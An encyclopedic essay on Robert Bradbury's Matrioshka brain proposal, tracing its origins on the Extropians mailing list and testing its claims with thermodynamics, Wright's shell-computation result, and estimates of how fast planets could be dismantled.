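# Robert Bradbury on Matrioshka brains and the physical limits of superintelligence

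## Robert Bradbury and the earlier idea of a planet-sized computer

Robert J. Bradbury (1956–2011) was an American technology writer who tried to work out how much thinking the laws of physics would allow. His best-known proposal is the Matrioshka brain, a hypothetical computer made of nested shells around a star, in which each shell runs on the heat given off by the shell inside it. He used the design to explore superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human. Even such a mind would need energy and matter, and would have to get rid of its heat. Bradbury started from an idea already circulating among his correspondents, the Jupiter brain, a single computer about the size of a planet, but he came to think this was the wrong shape.

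### Career and writings

Bradbury studied microbiology, and the first problem he took up was aging. According to *Remembering Robert Bradbury*, an obituary by a fellow futurist (Dvorsky, 2011), he was treating aging as solvable by 1991. He attributed it to genetic defects, poor biological programming and insufficient repair. In 1992 he founded Aeiveos Corporation, which then ran an aging-research group in partnership with an investor, Tako Ventures. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, supported the group indirectly, according to *CORRECTIONS* (Bradbury, 2001), in which Bradbury disputed a newspaper's account. Tako stopped investing in late 1997, and Bradbury's notes on planet-sized computers go back to about November of that year.

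Bradbury worked out much of the idea in public on the Extropians mailing list, which the Extropy Institute dates to 1991. "Extropy" was the group's word for the opposite of entropy. The Observer (1995) described the members as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians who wanted to go beyond the limits of biology and eventually move out to the stars. According to *a double feature on the extropians*, members included Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* covers some 256,000 messages over 20 years. Bradbury's posts there are often clearer than his longer writing because other members pressed him on the details and he answered, sometimes by admitting a mistake.

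His main work is a manuscript, *Matrioshka Brains*, which he dated 21 July 1999 and last modified in August 2004. It never went through peer review. When a reader praised it in the list thread *Matrioshka Brain detail*, Bradbury (1999) replied that it was "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation, and its numbers are best read as notes too. For a conference on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, he wrote a history of proposals for enclosing stars, which he said in the thread *Dyson shell redux* covered the material "in laborious detail". The astronomer Jason Wright (2020) cites Bradbury's 2001 work in a paper on the same subject. Bradbury also wrote a chapter on redesigning the solar system for *Year million* (Open Library, 2008), an anthology about the far future. He co-wrote two journal papers on SETI, one in 2006 with the astronomer Milan Ćirković and the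 other, *Dysonian Approach to SETI* (Bradbury, Cirkovic and Dvorsky, 2011), published after his death.

### The ideas he combined

In *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, Bradbury (2004) named the people he had drawn on, including the physicists Richard Feynman and Freeman Dyson. Feynman gave a lecture on very small machines on 29 December 1959, and Dyson published a paper on very large ones in *Science* about five months later, on 3 June 1960. Bradbury did not know whether Dyson had heard of the lecture. Neither man combined the two ideas at the time, and Bradbury saw his own contribution largely as combining them.

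The Sun puts out roughly 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and the Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of it. Dyson argued that a civilization whose energy needs kept growing would eventually want the rest, and could get it by surrounding its star with collectors. The collectors would warm up and glow in the infrared, so astronomers could look for them. The structure's current name, "Dyson sphere", is misleading because Dyson never specified a sphere. When readers wrote in, he replied that he had in mind a "swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits around the star" and that a rigid shell was mechanically impossible. Bradbury, whose own shells are also swarms, was bothered enough by the confusion to explain to a radio journalist, in *HISTORY* (Bradbury, 1999), how a simplified version of the idea had spread within weeks of Dyson's paper.

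In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilizations by how much power they use. A Type I civilization uses about as much power as its planet receives, a Type II civilization uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilization uses that of a galaxy. A civilization that built a complete Dyson sphere would be Type II, and it might use the power to run a Matrioshka brain. Bradbury took the Soviet literature seriously, and went with a Russian assistant to the Lenin Library in Moscow to collect every comment on Dyson's proposal he could find.

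Bradbury relied on Feynman and, more heavily, on Drexler for the small end of the scale. Feynman had argued that there was plenty of room at the bottom, meaning that physics permits machines far smaller than anyone then knew how to make. Drexler developed this into molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build machines atom by atom. One of the designs he worked out is the rod-logic computer, a mechanical computer with molecule-sized rods that slide in channels. A knob on one rod blocks or frees another, doing the job of a transistor. Drexler analyzed systems of this kind that would switch about a billion times a second. Bradbury treated rod logic as one candidate among several for what the Extropians called computronium, matter arranged to compute as well as possible under given conditions. He expected other materials, such as silicon or superconductors, to do better at some temperatures.

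All these computers produce waste heat, the energy a machine must give off after using it. A chip that draws 100 watts has to shed 100 watts, or it gets hotter until it fails. This heat can still drive another machine if that machine has somewhere colder to release its own heat.

There is also a floor under the heat that some operations release. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must give off at least

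kT ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. It is proportional to temperature, so a computer at a tenth of room temperature could in principle erase ten times as many bits with the same energy. Bradbury got the history of this wrong at first. In the early hours of 2 December 1999 he credited the limit to other physicists, and later that morning, after some sleep, Bradbury (1999), in *Reversible computing & MBrains*, corrected himself. He also explained the way around it. The limit applies to erasing, so a reversible computer, which keeps its intermediate results and then runs the calculation backward to clear them, can avoid most of the cost. In exchange it takes more time or needs more circuitry.

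The last part of the idea came from microbiology, where he had learned about organisms that live off what other organisms produce. In soil, for example, one group of bacteria gets its energy by turning ammonia into nitrite, and another by turning the nitrite into nitrate. Each group takes some of the available energy and leaves a product with less energy for the next. Bradbury credited this idea and Drexler's work with helping him toward a Dyson swarm in several layers.

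### The Jupiter brain and what Bradbury had against it

No one has established who invented the Jupiter brain. Bradbury wrote in 2004 that it was "most probably" Perry Metzger, on the early, private version of the Extropians list. In August 1999 another member also remembered first seeing the phrase "Jupiter-sized brain" in Metzger's posts. Replying in that thread, Anders Sandberg (1999, *Meme trace*) thought it originated with Keith Henson, who had joked about converting the mass of Jupiter into computers that would run copies of himself. Sandberg added that the novelist Olaf Stapledon was probably the first to imagine a planet-sized mind. These accounts are all memories from some years after the fact, and they need not conflict, since Henson could have had the idea and Metzger the phrase.

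The design is attractive because it is compact. No signal can travel faster than light, so the parts of a large computer have to wait for one another. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, an essay on Sandberg's blog, puts the delay across a sphere of radius R at 2R/c at most, where c is the speed of light, and the average delay between two random points at slightly more than R/c. For a sphere the size of Jupiter, the maximum is just under half a second and the average is about a quarter of a second, whereas light takes nearly 17 minutes to cross an orbit as wide as the Earth's.

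Bradbury nonetheless opened a list post in July 1999 by declaring Jupiter brains "an obsolete concept". He wrote in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (Bradbury 1999) that an object of that size cannot use all of a star's power without melting. He gave no calculation, but the claim is easy to check. Jupiter's radius is about a tenth of the Sun's, so its surface area is about a hundredth of the Sun's. To radiate the Sun's whole output, each square meter would have to emit a hundred times as much power as a square meter of the Sun. Because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, the surface would have to be a little over three times as hot as the Sun's, or about 18,000 kelvin. No known solid survives at even a third of that temperature. At 1,000 kelvin, already red-hot, the machine could radiate only about a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's output.

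So Bradbury was right, by an enormous margin, that the Jupiter brain wastes starlight. But this counts against the design only if the aim is to get as much computing as possible out of a star. Bradbury accepted this, and allowed that the compact design might give the quickest answer to a limited set of problems and "works great if you only have a few of them".

His objection about cooling applies even to a planet-sized computer that draws much less power. A solid computer makes heat throughout its volume but can lose it only at its surface, so a fluid has to carry the heat out. Bradbury argued that in something as big as Jupiter, friction in the pipes would use up most of the energy. His July post gives no figures for this, but his December post takes some from Drexler's book *Nanosystems*. Drexler put the heat from densely packed mechanical logic at about 10^12 watts per cubic meter, the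 output of a thousand large power stations and beyond any possible means of cooling. Drexler's own computer was only a cubic centimeter, and by Bradbury's reading its coolant already had to move at close to the speed of sound. Pumping harder makes the flow turbulent and increases the power needed, while thickening the walls to withstand the pressure slows heat transfer and moves the processors further apart.

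The argument is convincing for logic that runs hot, but weaker against a computer that makes hardly any heat, as the computer engineer and list member Wei Dai pointed out in the December exchange. Dai proposed that the core should use reversible logic and ship its unwanted bits elsewhere for erasure. The best core would then be a single supercooled sphere, which is close to a Jupiter brain. Bradbury answered that cooling anything below 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the background radiation that fills space, takes a great deal of energy. He added that below about 50 to 100 kelvin, the radiators have to be so large that they lengthen the signal paths. He also repeated that putting all the processors in one place would lose all the power to pumping. In that last reply, he assumed that the core still makes plenty of heat, which Dai had denied.

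Bradbury considered rescuing the compact design by filling the space around a star with many small Jupiter brains in nested layers. But a spherical brain radiates heat in every direction, so each one would warm those closer to the star as well as those further out. Every brain would then need reflectors or shielding against the others, and more power for cooling. He argued that at some point the material and energy spent on this would cancel the benefit of short signal paths, but he did not say how many brains it would take to reach that point.

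Sandberg was working on the same questions over the same years, 1997 to 1999, as Bradbury notes in his own history. But Sandberg (1999), in *The physics of information processing superobjects*, stayed with Jupiter brains. Hanson (1999), in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*, announced the paper to the list on 28 December. According to its abstract, the paper reviews the physical limits on density, speed, size, energy dissipation and communication. One of its examples, "Zeus", is a 9,000-kilometer sphere of nearly solid diamond-like material, built mostly of reversible circuits and molecular storage inside a radiation shield. Even if only 1% of its connections are long-range, the wiring between processors takes up more than 99.9% of the volume. Sandberg used reversible logic to address the heat problem, much as Dai suggested, while Bradbury accepted the heat and looked for a way to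 reuse it.

### The name and its date

Reference works, including Wikipedia's *Matrioshka brain*, often date the Matrioshka brain to 1997. According to the manuscript's dating note, the text was created on 21 July 1999 and derives from a discussion of Jupiter brains begun around November 1997. The earlier date therefore belongs to Bradbury's notes on the older idea.

The name appears in the post of 6 July 1999, where Bradbury wrote that he had "christened" the new architecture and explained that matrioshkas are carved Russian nesting dolls. He wanted a name as memorable as "black hole" because he believed an idea needs a cool name to become popular. He told the same story five years later, recalling a document that had used black holes to show how much a good name matters. The July post also outlines the design, in which layers of different computronium use one another's heat, and claims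 that they could use 80–90% of a star's energy, compared with perhaps 30% for a single shell. Bradbury said that the concept would be discussed at Bioastronomy '99, a conference in Hawaii, and that this would make it a "legitimate" scientific concept, "if there is such a thing". He dated the manuscript fifteen days after the post.

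## How nested shells would compute with a star's heat, and whether nesting helps

Each shell in the design is a swarm of separate machines orbiting the star. On each machine, a collector facing the star takes in light and converts part of it into power. The power runs a computer, which turns all of it into heat. A coolant carries the heat to a radiator on the far side, which gives it off as infrared light for the next shell out to collect. Energy is conserved, so a shell that takes in the Sun's full 3.8 × 10^26 watts gives off the same amount. But each shell is cooler than the one inside it, and a smaller share of the energy it gives off can do useful work.

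The limit on that share goes back to the nineteenth-century engineer Sadi Carnot. An engine that takes in heat at a temperature T_hot and gives off its waste heat at T_cold can turn at most

1 − T_cold/T_hot

of the heat into work. Sunlight has a temperature of about 5,800 kelvin, so a shell with radiators at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, could turn up to 95% of it into work. If the same shell ran on heat from another shell at 1,000 kelvin, the ceiling would be 70%.

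### Collectors, coolant and radiators

Solar cells could collect energy close to the star but would work poorly on the cooler shells further out. Jiang and Das (2025), in *From Earthbound to Stars*, used the design in a forecast of humanity's energy use. They note that a shell cooler than about 1,200 kelvin emits mostly infrared photons, which carry too little energy for present technology to convert efficiently. For such shells, they suggest using mirrors to concentrate the heat on an engine that would generate electricity.

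Bradbury thought the radiators and cooling fluid in each machine would probably far outweigh the computers themselves, and said this part still needed working out. From indirect conversations with Drexler, he gathered that even a one-cubic-centimeter nanocomputer drawing 100,000 watts would spend tens of percent of its power moving coolant.

The scheme also needs the heat to travel outward only. In December 1999 Wei Dai objected that each computing element would be "polluting everyone else with waste heat", and Bradbury replied that his layers radiate only away from the star. He did not explain how, and an ordinary flat panel radiates from both faces. In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), Jason Wright found a physically possible way to do it with optical circulators, which are devices with three ports. Light entering the first port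 leaves by the second, but light entering the second leaves by the third instead of going back. A shell with circulators could accept light from inside without radiating any of its own back inward.

Even without circulators, Dai's objection is weak if the shells differ enough in temperature. Radiated power rises steeply with temperature, so a 1,000-kelvin shell surrounded by one at 300 kelvin would get back less than 1% of the power it gives off.

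### Why the shells need different materials

Bradbury put each shell as close to the star as its materials could survive, because a smaller shell has shorter signal paths. His candidate materials were titanium carbide, aluminum oxide, diamond, silicon carbide, gallium arsenide, silicon, organic materials and high-temperature superconductors. The heat-resistant compounds belong near the star. According to Jiang and Das, diamond is stable up to about 1,275 kelvin and aluminum oxide melts at about 2,345. They would run each material at 50–80% of its limit to keep it strong, so a diamond machine could reach about 1,000 kelvin and an aluminum oxide machine about 1,900.

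Using many materials would also let the builders use more of the solar system's matter. A design that relied on one compound would run out of its scarcest element while other elements were left unused. Bradbury suspected that some layers would still hit this limit, such as those made of gallium arsenide. Silicon atoms outnumber gallium atoms in the solar system by tens of thousands to one, and arsenic is scarcer still. The superconducting layers could face a similar shortage, since yttrium, used in one of the best-known high-temperature superconductors, is about as rare as arsenic.

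Superconductors, which carry current without resistance, work only in the cold. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, calculated that an isolated object must be about 9 astronomical units (AU) from the Sun to stay cold enough without refrigeration for the common high-temperature type, which works below 93 kelvin, and about 900 AU for niobium, which needs 9.3 kelvin. One AU is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun. These distances double for a complete shell, because it can lose heat only outward, while an isolated object loses heat in every direction.

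Bradbury therefore put the superconducting layers among the outermost. He did not expect them to help much, because they do not remove the trade-off between erasing bits and reversing calculations, which he thought was the main limitation.

### How large each shell has to be

A shell's temperature fixes its size. If a shell of radius R radiates like an ideal black surface, the power it gives off is

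L = 4πR²σT⁴

where T is the temperature in kelvin and σ, the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. With L set to the Sun's output, the radii come out as follows.

| Temperature | Radius | Position in the solar system | Area, relative to the 1,000 K shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 AU | well inside Mercury's orbit | 1 |
| 300 K | 1.7 AU | just beyond Mars | about 120 |
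| 100 K | 15 AU | between Saturn and Uranus | 10,000 |
| 30 K | 170 AU | over five times as far out as Neptune | about 1.2 million |

Halving a shell's temperature quadruples the radius it needs to radiate the same power, and multiplies its area by 16. Bradbury's manuscript puts the final stage of the machine at 5 AU and below 30 kelvin, but a shell of that size at 30 kelvin could radiate less than a thousandth of the Sun's output. To radiate all of it from 5 AU, the surface would have to be at about 176 kelvin. The manuscript's distance and temperature can both be right only if the final stage runs on a small fraction of the Sun's power. They are also hard to reconcile with Bradbury's list post of December 1999, where he wrote that at full solar power the radiators of a superconducting layer "have to be out beyond the orbits of the outer planets". By the formula, a shell below the 77 kelvin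 of liquid nitrogen has to be at least 26 AU out, close to Neptune's orbit, so the post is about right and the manuscript's figure looks like a slip.

### The claim that nesting uses more of the star

Bradbury gave no calculation for his claim that nesting would raise the use of a star's energy from about 30% to 80–90%. One way to get similar numbers is to assume that each shell uses 30% of the energy the earlier shells left unused. Five shells would then use 83% of the energy at least once, and six would use 88%.

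The weak point is the assumed 30% efficiency, which is reasonable for a solar cell of the 1990s but far below the Carnot limit of 95% for a single shell at 300 kelvin. A more realistic formula, used for engines that have to deliver power at a useful rate, replaces the ratio of temperatures with its square root. By that formula, a single shell could still reach 77% at 300 kelvin and 87% at 100 kelvin. Builders who could take planets apart could presumably also improve on a 30% collector, and a single shell with a better collector would do about as well as Bradbury's whole stack.

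### Wright's result for computing at the Landauer limit

Wright's objection goes further than this, because it holds even if every engine and computer is perfect. Wright started from entropy, roughly the disorder that heat carries. Erasing one bit creates at least k ln 2 of entropy, and the computer has to send that entropy away with its waste heat. So the number of bits a shell can erase depends on how much more entropy leaves with its infrared light than arrived with the starlight. Light with power L and temperature T carries entropy at a rate of (4/3)L/T. Subtracting what arrives from what leaves and dividing by k ln 2 gives the rate of computation:

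r = (4/3) (L/(kT ln 2)) (1 − T/T*)

Here r is the number of operations per second, counting each erased bit as one operation, T is the temperature of the shell, and T* is the temperature of the star. The last bracket is again Carnot's limit. The factor of 4/3 comes from the pressure of light. Wright (2020) left this factor out of an earlier version of the formula, which gave about 10^47 operations per second for a shell at 1 AU.

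A single shell at 300 kelvin around the Sun could carry out 1.67 × 10^47 operations per second. If a second shell at 1,000 kelvin sits inside it, the inner shell runs on sunlight and performs 0.44 × 10^47. The outer shell then receives heat at 1,000 kelvin instead of sunlight at 5,800 kelvin, so its rate drops to 1.24 × 10^47. The total is still 1.67 × 10^47, allowing for rounding.

The formula is proportional to 1/T − 1/T*, so the inner shell contributes 1/1,000 − 1/5,800 and the outer one 1/300 − 1/1,000. When the two are added, the 1/1,000 terms cancel, and the same happens with any number of shells at any temperatures. An inner shell can therefore do some of the outer shell's computation, but it cannot increase the total. Each shell also needs its own navigation, collectors and radiators, so the best design has only the outermost one.

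Wright repeated the calculation for real engines, using the square-root formula and a general version that covers other imperfect engines, and found that inner shells always reduce the total computation. Each time heat passes through an imperfect engine, the engine creates entropy that contributes nothing to computing, and nesting sends the same energy through more engines. In the example above, the pair of shells would perform 1.11 × 10^47 operations per second, about 19% fewer than the 1.36 × 10^47 for the outer shell alone.

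Reversible computing would not obviously make nesting more useful, because even a reversible computer makes errors, and correcting them requires erasing bits. Wright's formula then limits the rate of erasures instead of the rate of operations, and the sum over the shells is the same.

### When nesting does help

Wright allowed one exception, in which nesting helps computing. If a computer works far above the Landauer limit, and an operation uses the same energy at any temperature, the number of operations depends only on how much work the engines deliver. Nesting increases that work because the same energy can do work more than once. The inner shell turns most of the sunlight into work, the computers turn the work into heat, and the next shell turns part of that heat back into work. Wright calculated that five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvin could together do work equal to 3.56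 times the star's output. This doesn't violate energy conservation, because the star's output leaves the system exactly once. An infinite number of shells over the same temperature range would reach only about 5.4 times the star's output.

The table compares the cases for the same two shells around the Sun. It assumes 10^-16 joules per operation for the exception.

| Computers and engines | 300 K shell alone (operations per second) | With a 1,000 K shell inside it |
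|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, perfect engines | 1.67 × 10^47 | 1.67 × 10^47 |
| Landauer limit, square-root formula | 1.36 × 10^47 | 1.11 × 10^47 |
| Fixed cost per operation, perfect engines | 3.6 × 10^42 | 5.8 × 10^42 |

Bradbury estimated that his machine would perform 10^42 operations per second on 10^26 watts, or 10^-16 joules per operation, according to Gurses (2026), *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*. At 300 kelvin that is about 35,000 times the Landauer limit. The margin may be smaller, because one of Bradbury's operations could be a whole instruction rather than a single switch flip. Gurses counts at least one elementary operation for each bit of an instruction's result, which reduces the margin to about 500 for 64-bit numbers. The machines would be close to the limit only if each instruction erased tens of thousands of bits.

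So they are probably far above the limit, but that alone doesn't make nesting help. Suppose that every operation used 35,000 times the Landauer limit at every temperature. The energy per operation would still be proportional to temperature, so the 1/1,000 would still cancel and the inner shell would still add nothing. Nesting helps only when the energy per operation falls more slowly than the temperature.

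It is hard to say whether rod logic meets this condition. Drexler's design is reversible, and Bradbury explained that its main remaining energy loss is a small amount of friction. Friction losses shrink as a machine slows down. They may also shrink as it cools, since the atoms in a cold solid vibrate less, but using a single figure of 10^-16 joules for the whole structure leaves this out. If the friction stayed the same at every temperature, the second shell would add about 60%, as in the table. If it fell in proportion to temperature, the gain would be zero, and if it fell faster, the inner shell would reduce the total computation.

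Ordinary transistors fit the exception better. The energy needed to switch one depends mainly on its voltage and how much charge it moves. Gurses gives 6.5 × 10^-16 joules for a high-performance gate in 2023, more than 200,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. Builders with computers like today's would therefore have a good reason to nest their shells, provided the electronics could survive the heat. Adding shells at 1,000 and 300 kelvin inside one at 100 kelvin would more than double the work while increasing the total radiator area by little more than 1%. The advantage of nesting would disappear as the builders' computers approached the Landauer limit. Nesting makes up for inefficient computers, whereas Bradbury presented it as the best design for a civilization near the limits of physics.

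### Small and hot, or large and cold

If one shell is enough, its temperature still matters, because a colder shell operating at the Landauer limit can perform more operations with the same starlight. Wright estimated that a shell around the Sun could perform at most about 10^49 operations per second, with its surface near 4 kelvin. That rate is about a hundred times his estimate for a shell at 1 AU.

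The rate of computation, however, grows only with the fourth root of the area, so doubling the rate takes 16 times as much material, and doubling the material increases the rate by only about 20%. Wright concluded that temperatures close to that of the surrounding space were very unlikely, and that 100 kelvin or more was a reasonable range to search.

Builders with little material should put it as close to the star as they can without melting it. Wright considered a single satellite, which gets more light as it moves inward but converts it less efficiently. The gain in light outweighs the loss in efficiency until the satellite is about 1.6 stellar radii from the star's center, where its surface would be hotter than any known solid can stand. As the builders added material, the swarm would thicken until its members blocked one another's light, and only then would it be worth moving outward.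 Once the swarm captured about a tenth of the starlight, each additional gram would bring very little benefit.

Bradbury had already recognized some of this. He acknowledged in his manuscript that small, hot machines might outperform large, cold ones, and in December 1999 he agreed with a reader that getting larger "has diminishing returns on investment".

Later work mostly repeats Wright's preference or disputes how important material is. In *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026) accept that compact, hot spheres compute faster per unit of mass, and apply this to machines around black holes. Wright co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent support. The paper also mentions the astronomer Brian Lacki's argument for very cold spheres.

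Garrett's reply to Wright accepts the formulas but argues that an old civilization might be short of energy rather than material. Such a civilization would care about how much computing it gets from each joule, and near the Landauer limit a joule erases 30 times as many bits at 10 kelvin as at 300. Garrett also thinks the material could be very thin, since solar sails already weigh 1 to 10 grams per square meter. At 5 grams per square meter, a swarm that radiated the Sun's whole output at 12 kelvin would need about 0.4 of Jupiter's mass, and a closed shell would need twice that. Around a small red dwarf, a similar swarm would need a fifth of the Earth's mass.

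These numbers depend almost entirely on the thickness of the material. Wright had in mind components a few meters thick. A closed shell at 12 kelvin, one meter thick and as dense as water, would have more than a hundred times the Sun's mass. A thin film would have far less, but at 12 kelvin each watt of computing needs 425 square meters of it, and there is very little mass available for the coolant that Bradbury expected to outweigh the computers. The processors would probably have to be spread thinly across the film. Garrett's proposal is also a single layer, and each piece collects its own starlight. It therefore supports Bradbury's cold outer shell but gives no reason to build the inner ones.

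## How fast such a mind could be built, and what would limit its thought

Even a thin shell around the Sun would need far more material than people have ever mined, and Bradbury proposed to get it by taking planets apart. Self-replicating factories, which build copies of themselves from local rock, would do the work. They would start with small rocky bodies and leave the gas giants until last. Bradbury gave the mailing list his estimates in July 1999, and another member, Eugene Leitl, quoted them in his reply, *SPACE* (1999). Mercury would take about 11 days, and everything else except Saturn and Jupiter about 12 years. Saturn would then take about 60 years and Jupiter 600, even if the builders used all the Sun's power.

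### Why the gas giants come last

The order follows from gravity. To take a planet apart, the builders have to pull every piece of it away from all the others. The energy this takes is the planet's gravitational binding energy. For a sphere of uniform density it is

U = 3GM²/(5R)

where M is the mass, R is the radius and G is the gravitational constant. The third column of the table shows how long the Sun takes to put out that much energy.

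| Planet | Binding energy (joules) | Time at the Sun's full output | Bradbury's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10^30 | 78 minutes | 11 days |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10^32 | 7 days | within the 12 years |
| Uranus | 1.2 × 10^34 | 1 year | within the 12 years |
| Neptune | 1.7 × 10^34 | 1.4 years | within the 12 years |
| Saturn | 2.2 × 10^35 | 18 years | 60 years |
| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10^36 | 170 years | 600 years |

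Jupiter has nearly 6,000 times Mercury's mass but takes more than a million times the energy to dismantle. Bradbury's estimates of how long dismantling would take are roughly three to five times the minimum for the planets other than Mercury, which leaves some room for wasted energy. To be cautious, he also assumed that his machines would break every chemical bond in a planet. On a small planet, this takes more energy than overcoming gravity. Separating a kilogram of iron into atoms takes about 7.5 million joules, while lifting the average kilogram out of Mercury takes about 5.4 million.

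The builders could not skip the giant planets, because bodies with a hard surface make up less than 1% of the planets' total mass, according to *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators*. Most of the carbon is also in the outer solar system, so Bradbury expected builders to use iron, silicon and aluminum first and diamond much later. In *Self-replicating factories* (Bradbury 1999), he doubted that anyone would give up all their power for 12 years to get that carbon unless they could also run fusion reactors on the hydrogen in Jupiter and Saturn.

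The Sun would be the next source of material after the planets. In comments on Wikipedia's *Talk:Matrioshka brain*, Bradbury suggested lifting material out of it, keeping the heavier elements for construction and returning the hydrogen and helium. He said only that this would take a long time. Taking the whole Sun apart would require as much energy as it emits in tens of millions of years.

### Eleven days for Mercury

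Mercury's binding energy equals only what the Sun puts out in 78 minutes, so most of the 11 days would go into building up the machinery. In a *SPACE* post, Bradbury (1999) described solar collectors that beam power down to the planet to run mines and mass drivers, electromagnetic launchers that throw material into space. The material becomes more collectors, and the cycle repeats.

He did not show his arithmetic in the post, but one can reconstruct something close to it. At Mercury's distance, going from one square meter of collector to a complete shell takes about 75 doublings, so 11 days allows three and a half hours for each. Earlier that month, in *SETSIs* (Bradbury 1999), he had taken from Drexler a doubling time of under 10,000 seconds, or a little less than three hours, for large-scale industrial equipment. There would also be enough energy. He assumed that collectors weigh a kilogram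 per square meter, and launching a kilogram from Mercury's surface takes about 9 million joules. A collector that used only a tenth of its sunlight would supply that much energy in about 10,000 seconds. The complete shell would contain about an eighth of Mercury's mass.

He misapplied the same kind of arithmetic in *SETSIs*, where he wrote that such growth rates "allow you to manipulate galactic masses within a few weeks". A kilogram would reach the mass of the galaxy after about 140 doublings, or 16 days. But he added that the material and energy had to be available locally, and the galaxy's cannot be, because it is about 100,000 light-years across.

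Leitl thought the real difficulty with Mercury was heat. He doubted that delicate machines could survive even ten times the sunlight the planet already gets, and told Bradbury he must be hiding "a few big envelopes" of calculations. A rough calculation supports him. If the builders lifted all of Mercury in 11 days, and waste heat amounted to only 10% of the energy needed for the lifting, the planet's surface would average about 14,500 kelvin, more than twice as hot as the Sun's. This assumes that the heat leaves from the planet's own surface.

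Bradbury conceded in *Planetary Dismantlement* (Bradbury 1999) that he had glossed over this, and offered several ways around it. The planet itself could absorb heat at first, which would melt the rock and make it easier to handle. Radiators could stand on diamond towers that machines kept extending from the bottom. Or the builders could boil the planet and let the vapor condense on surfaces further out. In the example above, radiators at 1,000 kelvin would need about 44,000 times Mercury's surface area. At a kilogram per square meter, they would weigh about a hundred-thousandth as much as the planet, so there is plenty of material. But he had no design for carrying the heat from the ground to the radiators.

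Later estimates are slower. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated that taking Mercury apart would take about 31 years. Even at that pace, the same 10% of waste would keep the surface at about 2,600 kelvin on average, well above the melting point of iron. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* finds that heat is mainly a problem later in the work, when the most power is arriving. It is also uncertain whether the factories could copy themselves at all. Bradbury simulated their growth but had no flowsheet, the step-by-step plan by which a plant turns ore into parts. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) argues that replication may be harder than arithmetic suggests, and asks anyone who disagrees to provide a flowsheet.

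### A slower route in ordinary silicon

Bradbury thought the machine could be built without waiting for molecular nanotechnology. His manuscript describes a shell of ordinary silicon chips, finished by 2250, that uses most of the silicon in Venus. In August 1999 he put the number of chips at 10^24, each somewhat better than Merced, a server processor that Intel was about to release. The Sun would supply each chip with about 380 watts, which is reasonable. If Venus has roughly the Earth's composition, there would be about three-quarters of a kilogram of silicon per chip, most of which would presumably go into collectors and supports. At a few billion instructions per second per chip, the shell would be some 200 million times slower than the full design, which he expected to perform 10^42 operations per second.

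The date came from extrapolating the growth of silicon wafer production. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, said that the same method applied to horses in the nineteenth century would predict a Dyson shell made of manure. Bradbury replied that silicon, unlike manure, is a good building material, and that people can use only so much transportation but keep finding uses for computers.

Finney was right to distrust the extrapolation. The industry then made roughly 5 million kilograms of wafers a year, and production would have to double about 57 times to match the silicon content of Venus. To finish by 2250, it would have to grow by about 17% a year. Since 2000 it has grown by roughly 5% a year, and at that rate the shell would be ready around 2800. Self-replicating factories could shorten that time. Bradbury cited a 1980 NASA study that found such factories could be built with ordinary large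 parts, but would be slow to double. He suggested speeding them up with standard blocks, perhaps a millimeter across or less, that would snap together and contain simple processors and plumbing.

### His forecasts for computers and brains

Bradbury expected desktop computers to match the human brain by 2005–2010 and atom-by-atom assembly to arrive by 2010–2015. Both forecasts were too early. IBM researchers had moved single atoms into place in 1989, but nobody has since built a general-purpose assembler. He also expected ordinary transistors to run into trouble around 2012, when a key insulating layer would be only five atoms thick. Chipmakers reached that thickness several years sooner and got around the problem by changing the insulator.

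Whether desktops have matched the brain depends on how many operations per second the brain performs, and Bradbury misstates his estimate of that number. The figures he multiplies come to 3 × 10^15, but he gives the result as 300 trillion, which is ten times less. At the 1990s pace of improvement, a tenfold gain took about five years. The forecast was wrong with either figure. The best consumer graphics cards of 2010 managed a few trillion operations per second, and cards did not reach 300 trillion until about 2022, and then only for low-precision arithmetic.

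The slip hardly matters for a Matrioshka brain, which at 10^42 operations per second would equal about 3 × 10^26 human brains by the higher estimate of the brain's speed and ten times as many by the lower one. In his 2008 chapter, which Strange Horizons reviewed, Bradbury compared the gap between such a machine and a human with the gap between a human and a nematode worm. He put the human's advantage over the worm at a billionfold and the machine's advantage over a human at "ten million billion times greater" than that, which makes the machine about 10^25 times as capable as a person.

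These comparisons treat intelligence as a number of operations per second. That is a fair measure of how many brains a machine could simulate at once, if someone knew how to simulate one, but a poor guide to how much better the machine would think. A graphics card that reached 300 trillion operations per second in 2022 could not do a person's job until someone gave it the right software, and the same card runs better software every year. Training one of the largest AI models of the mid-2020s took roughly 10^26 operations. A Matrioshka brain could repeat that training 10^16 times a second, but no one knows how much more intelligent this would make it.

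### Why a larger brain thinks more slowly

Those operations would be spread over great distances. A signal would take two and a half minutes to cross the shell at 1,000 kelvin, almost half an hour at 300 kelvin, more than four hours at 100 kelvin, and two days at 30 kelvin. Signals cross a human brain in a few hundredths of a second. Small groups of neighboring processors could still think very quickly, but any thought involving the whole machine would be slow.

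Jeff Davis, a reader of the manuscript, raised this trade-off with Bradbury in December 1999, and Bradbury agreed. A shell four times as wide can run at half the temperature, so computers at the Landauer limit can erase twice as many bits per second with the same starlight, and the brain does more thinking in total. But signals take four times as long to cross the shell, so each large thought takes longer.

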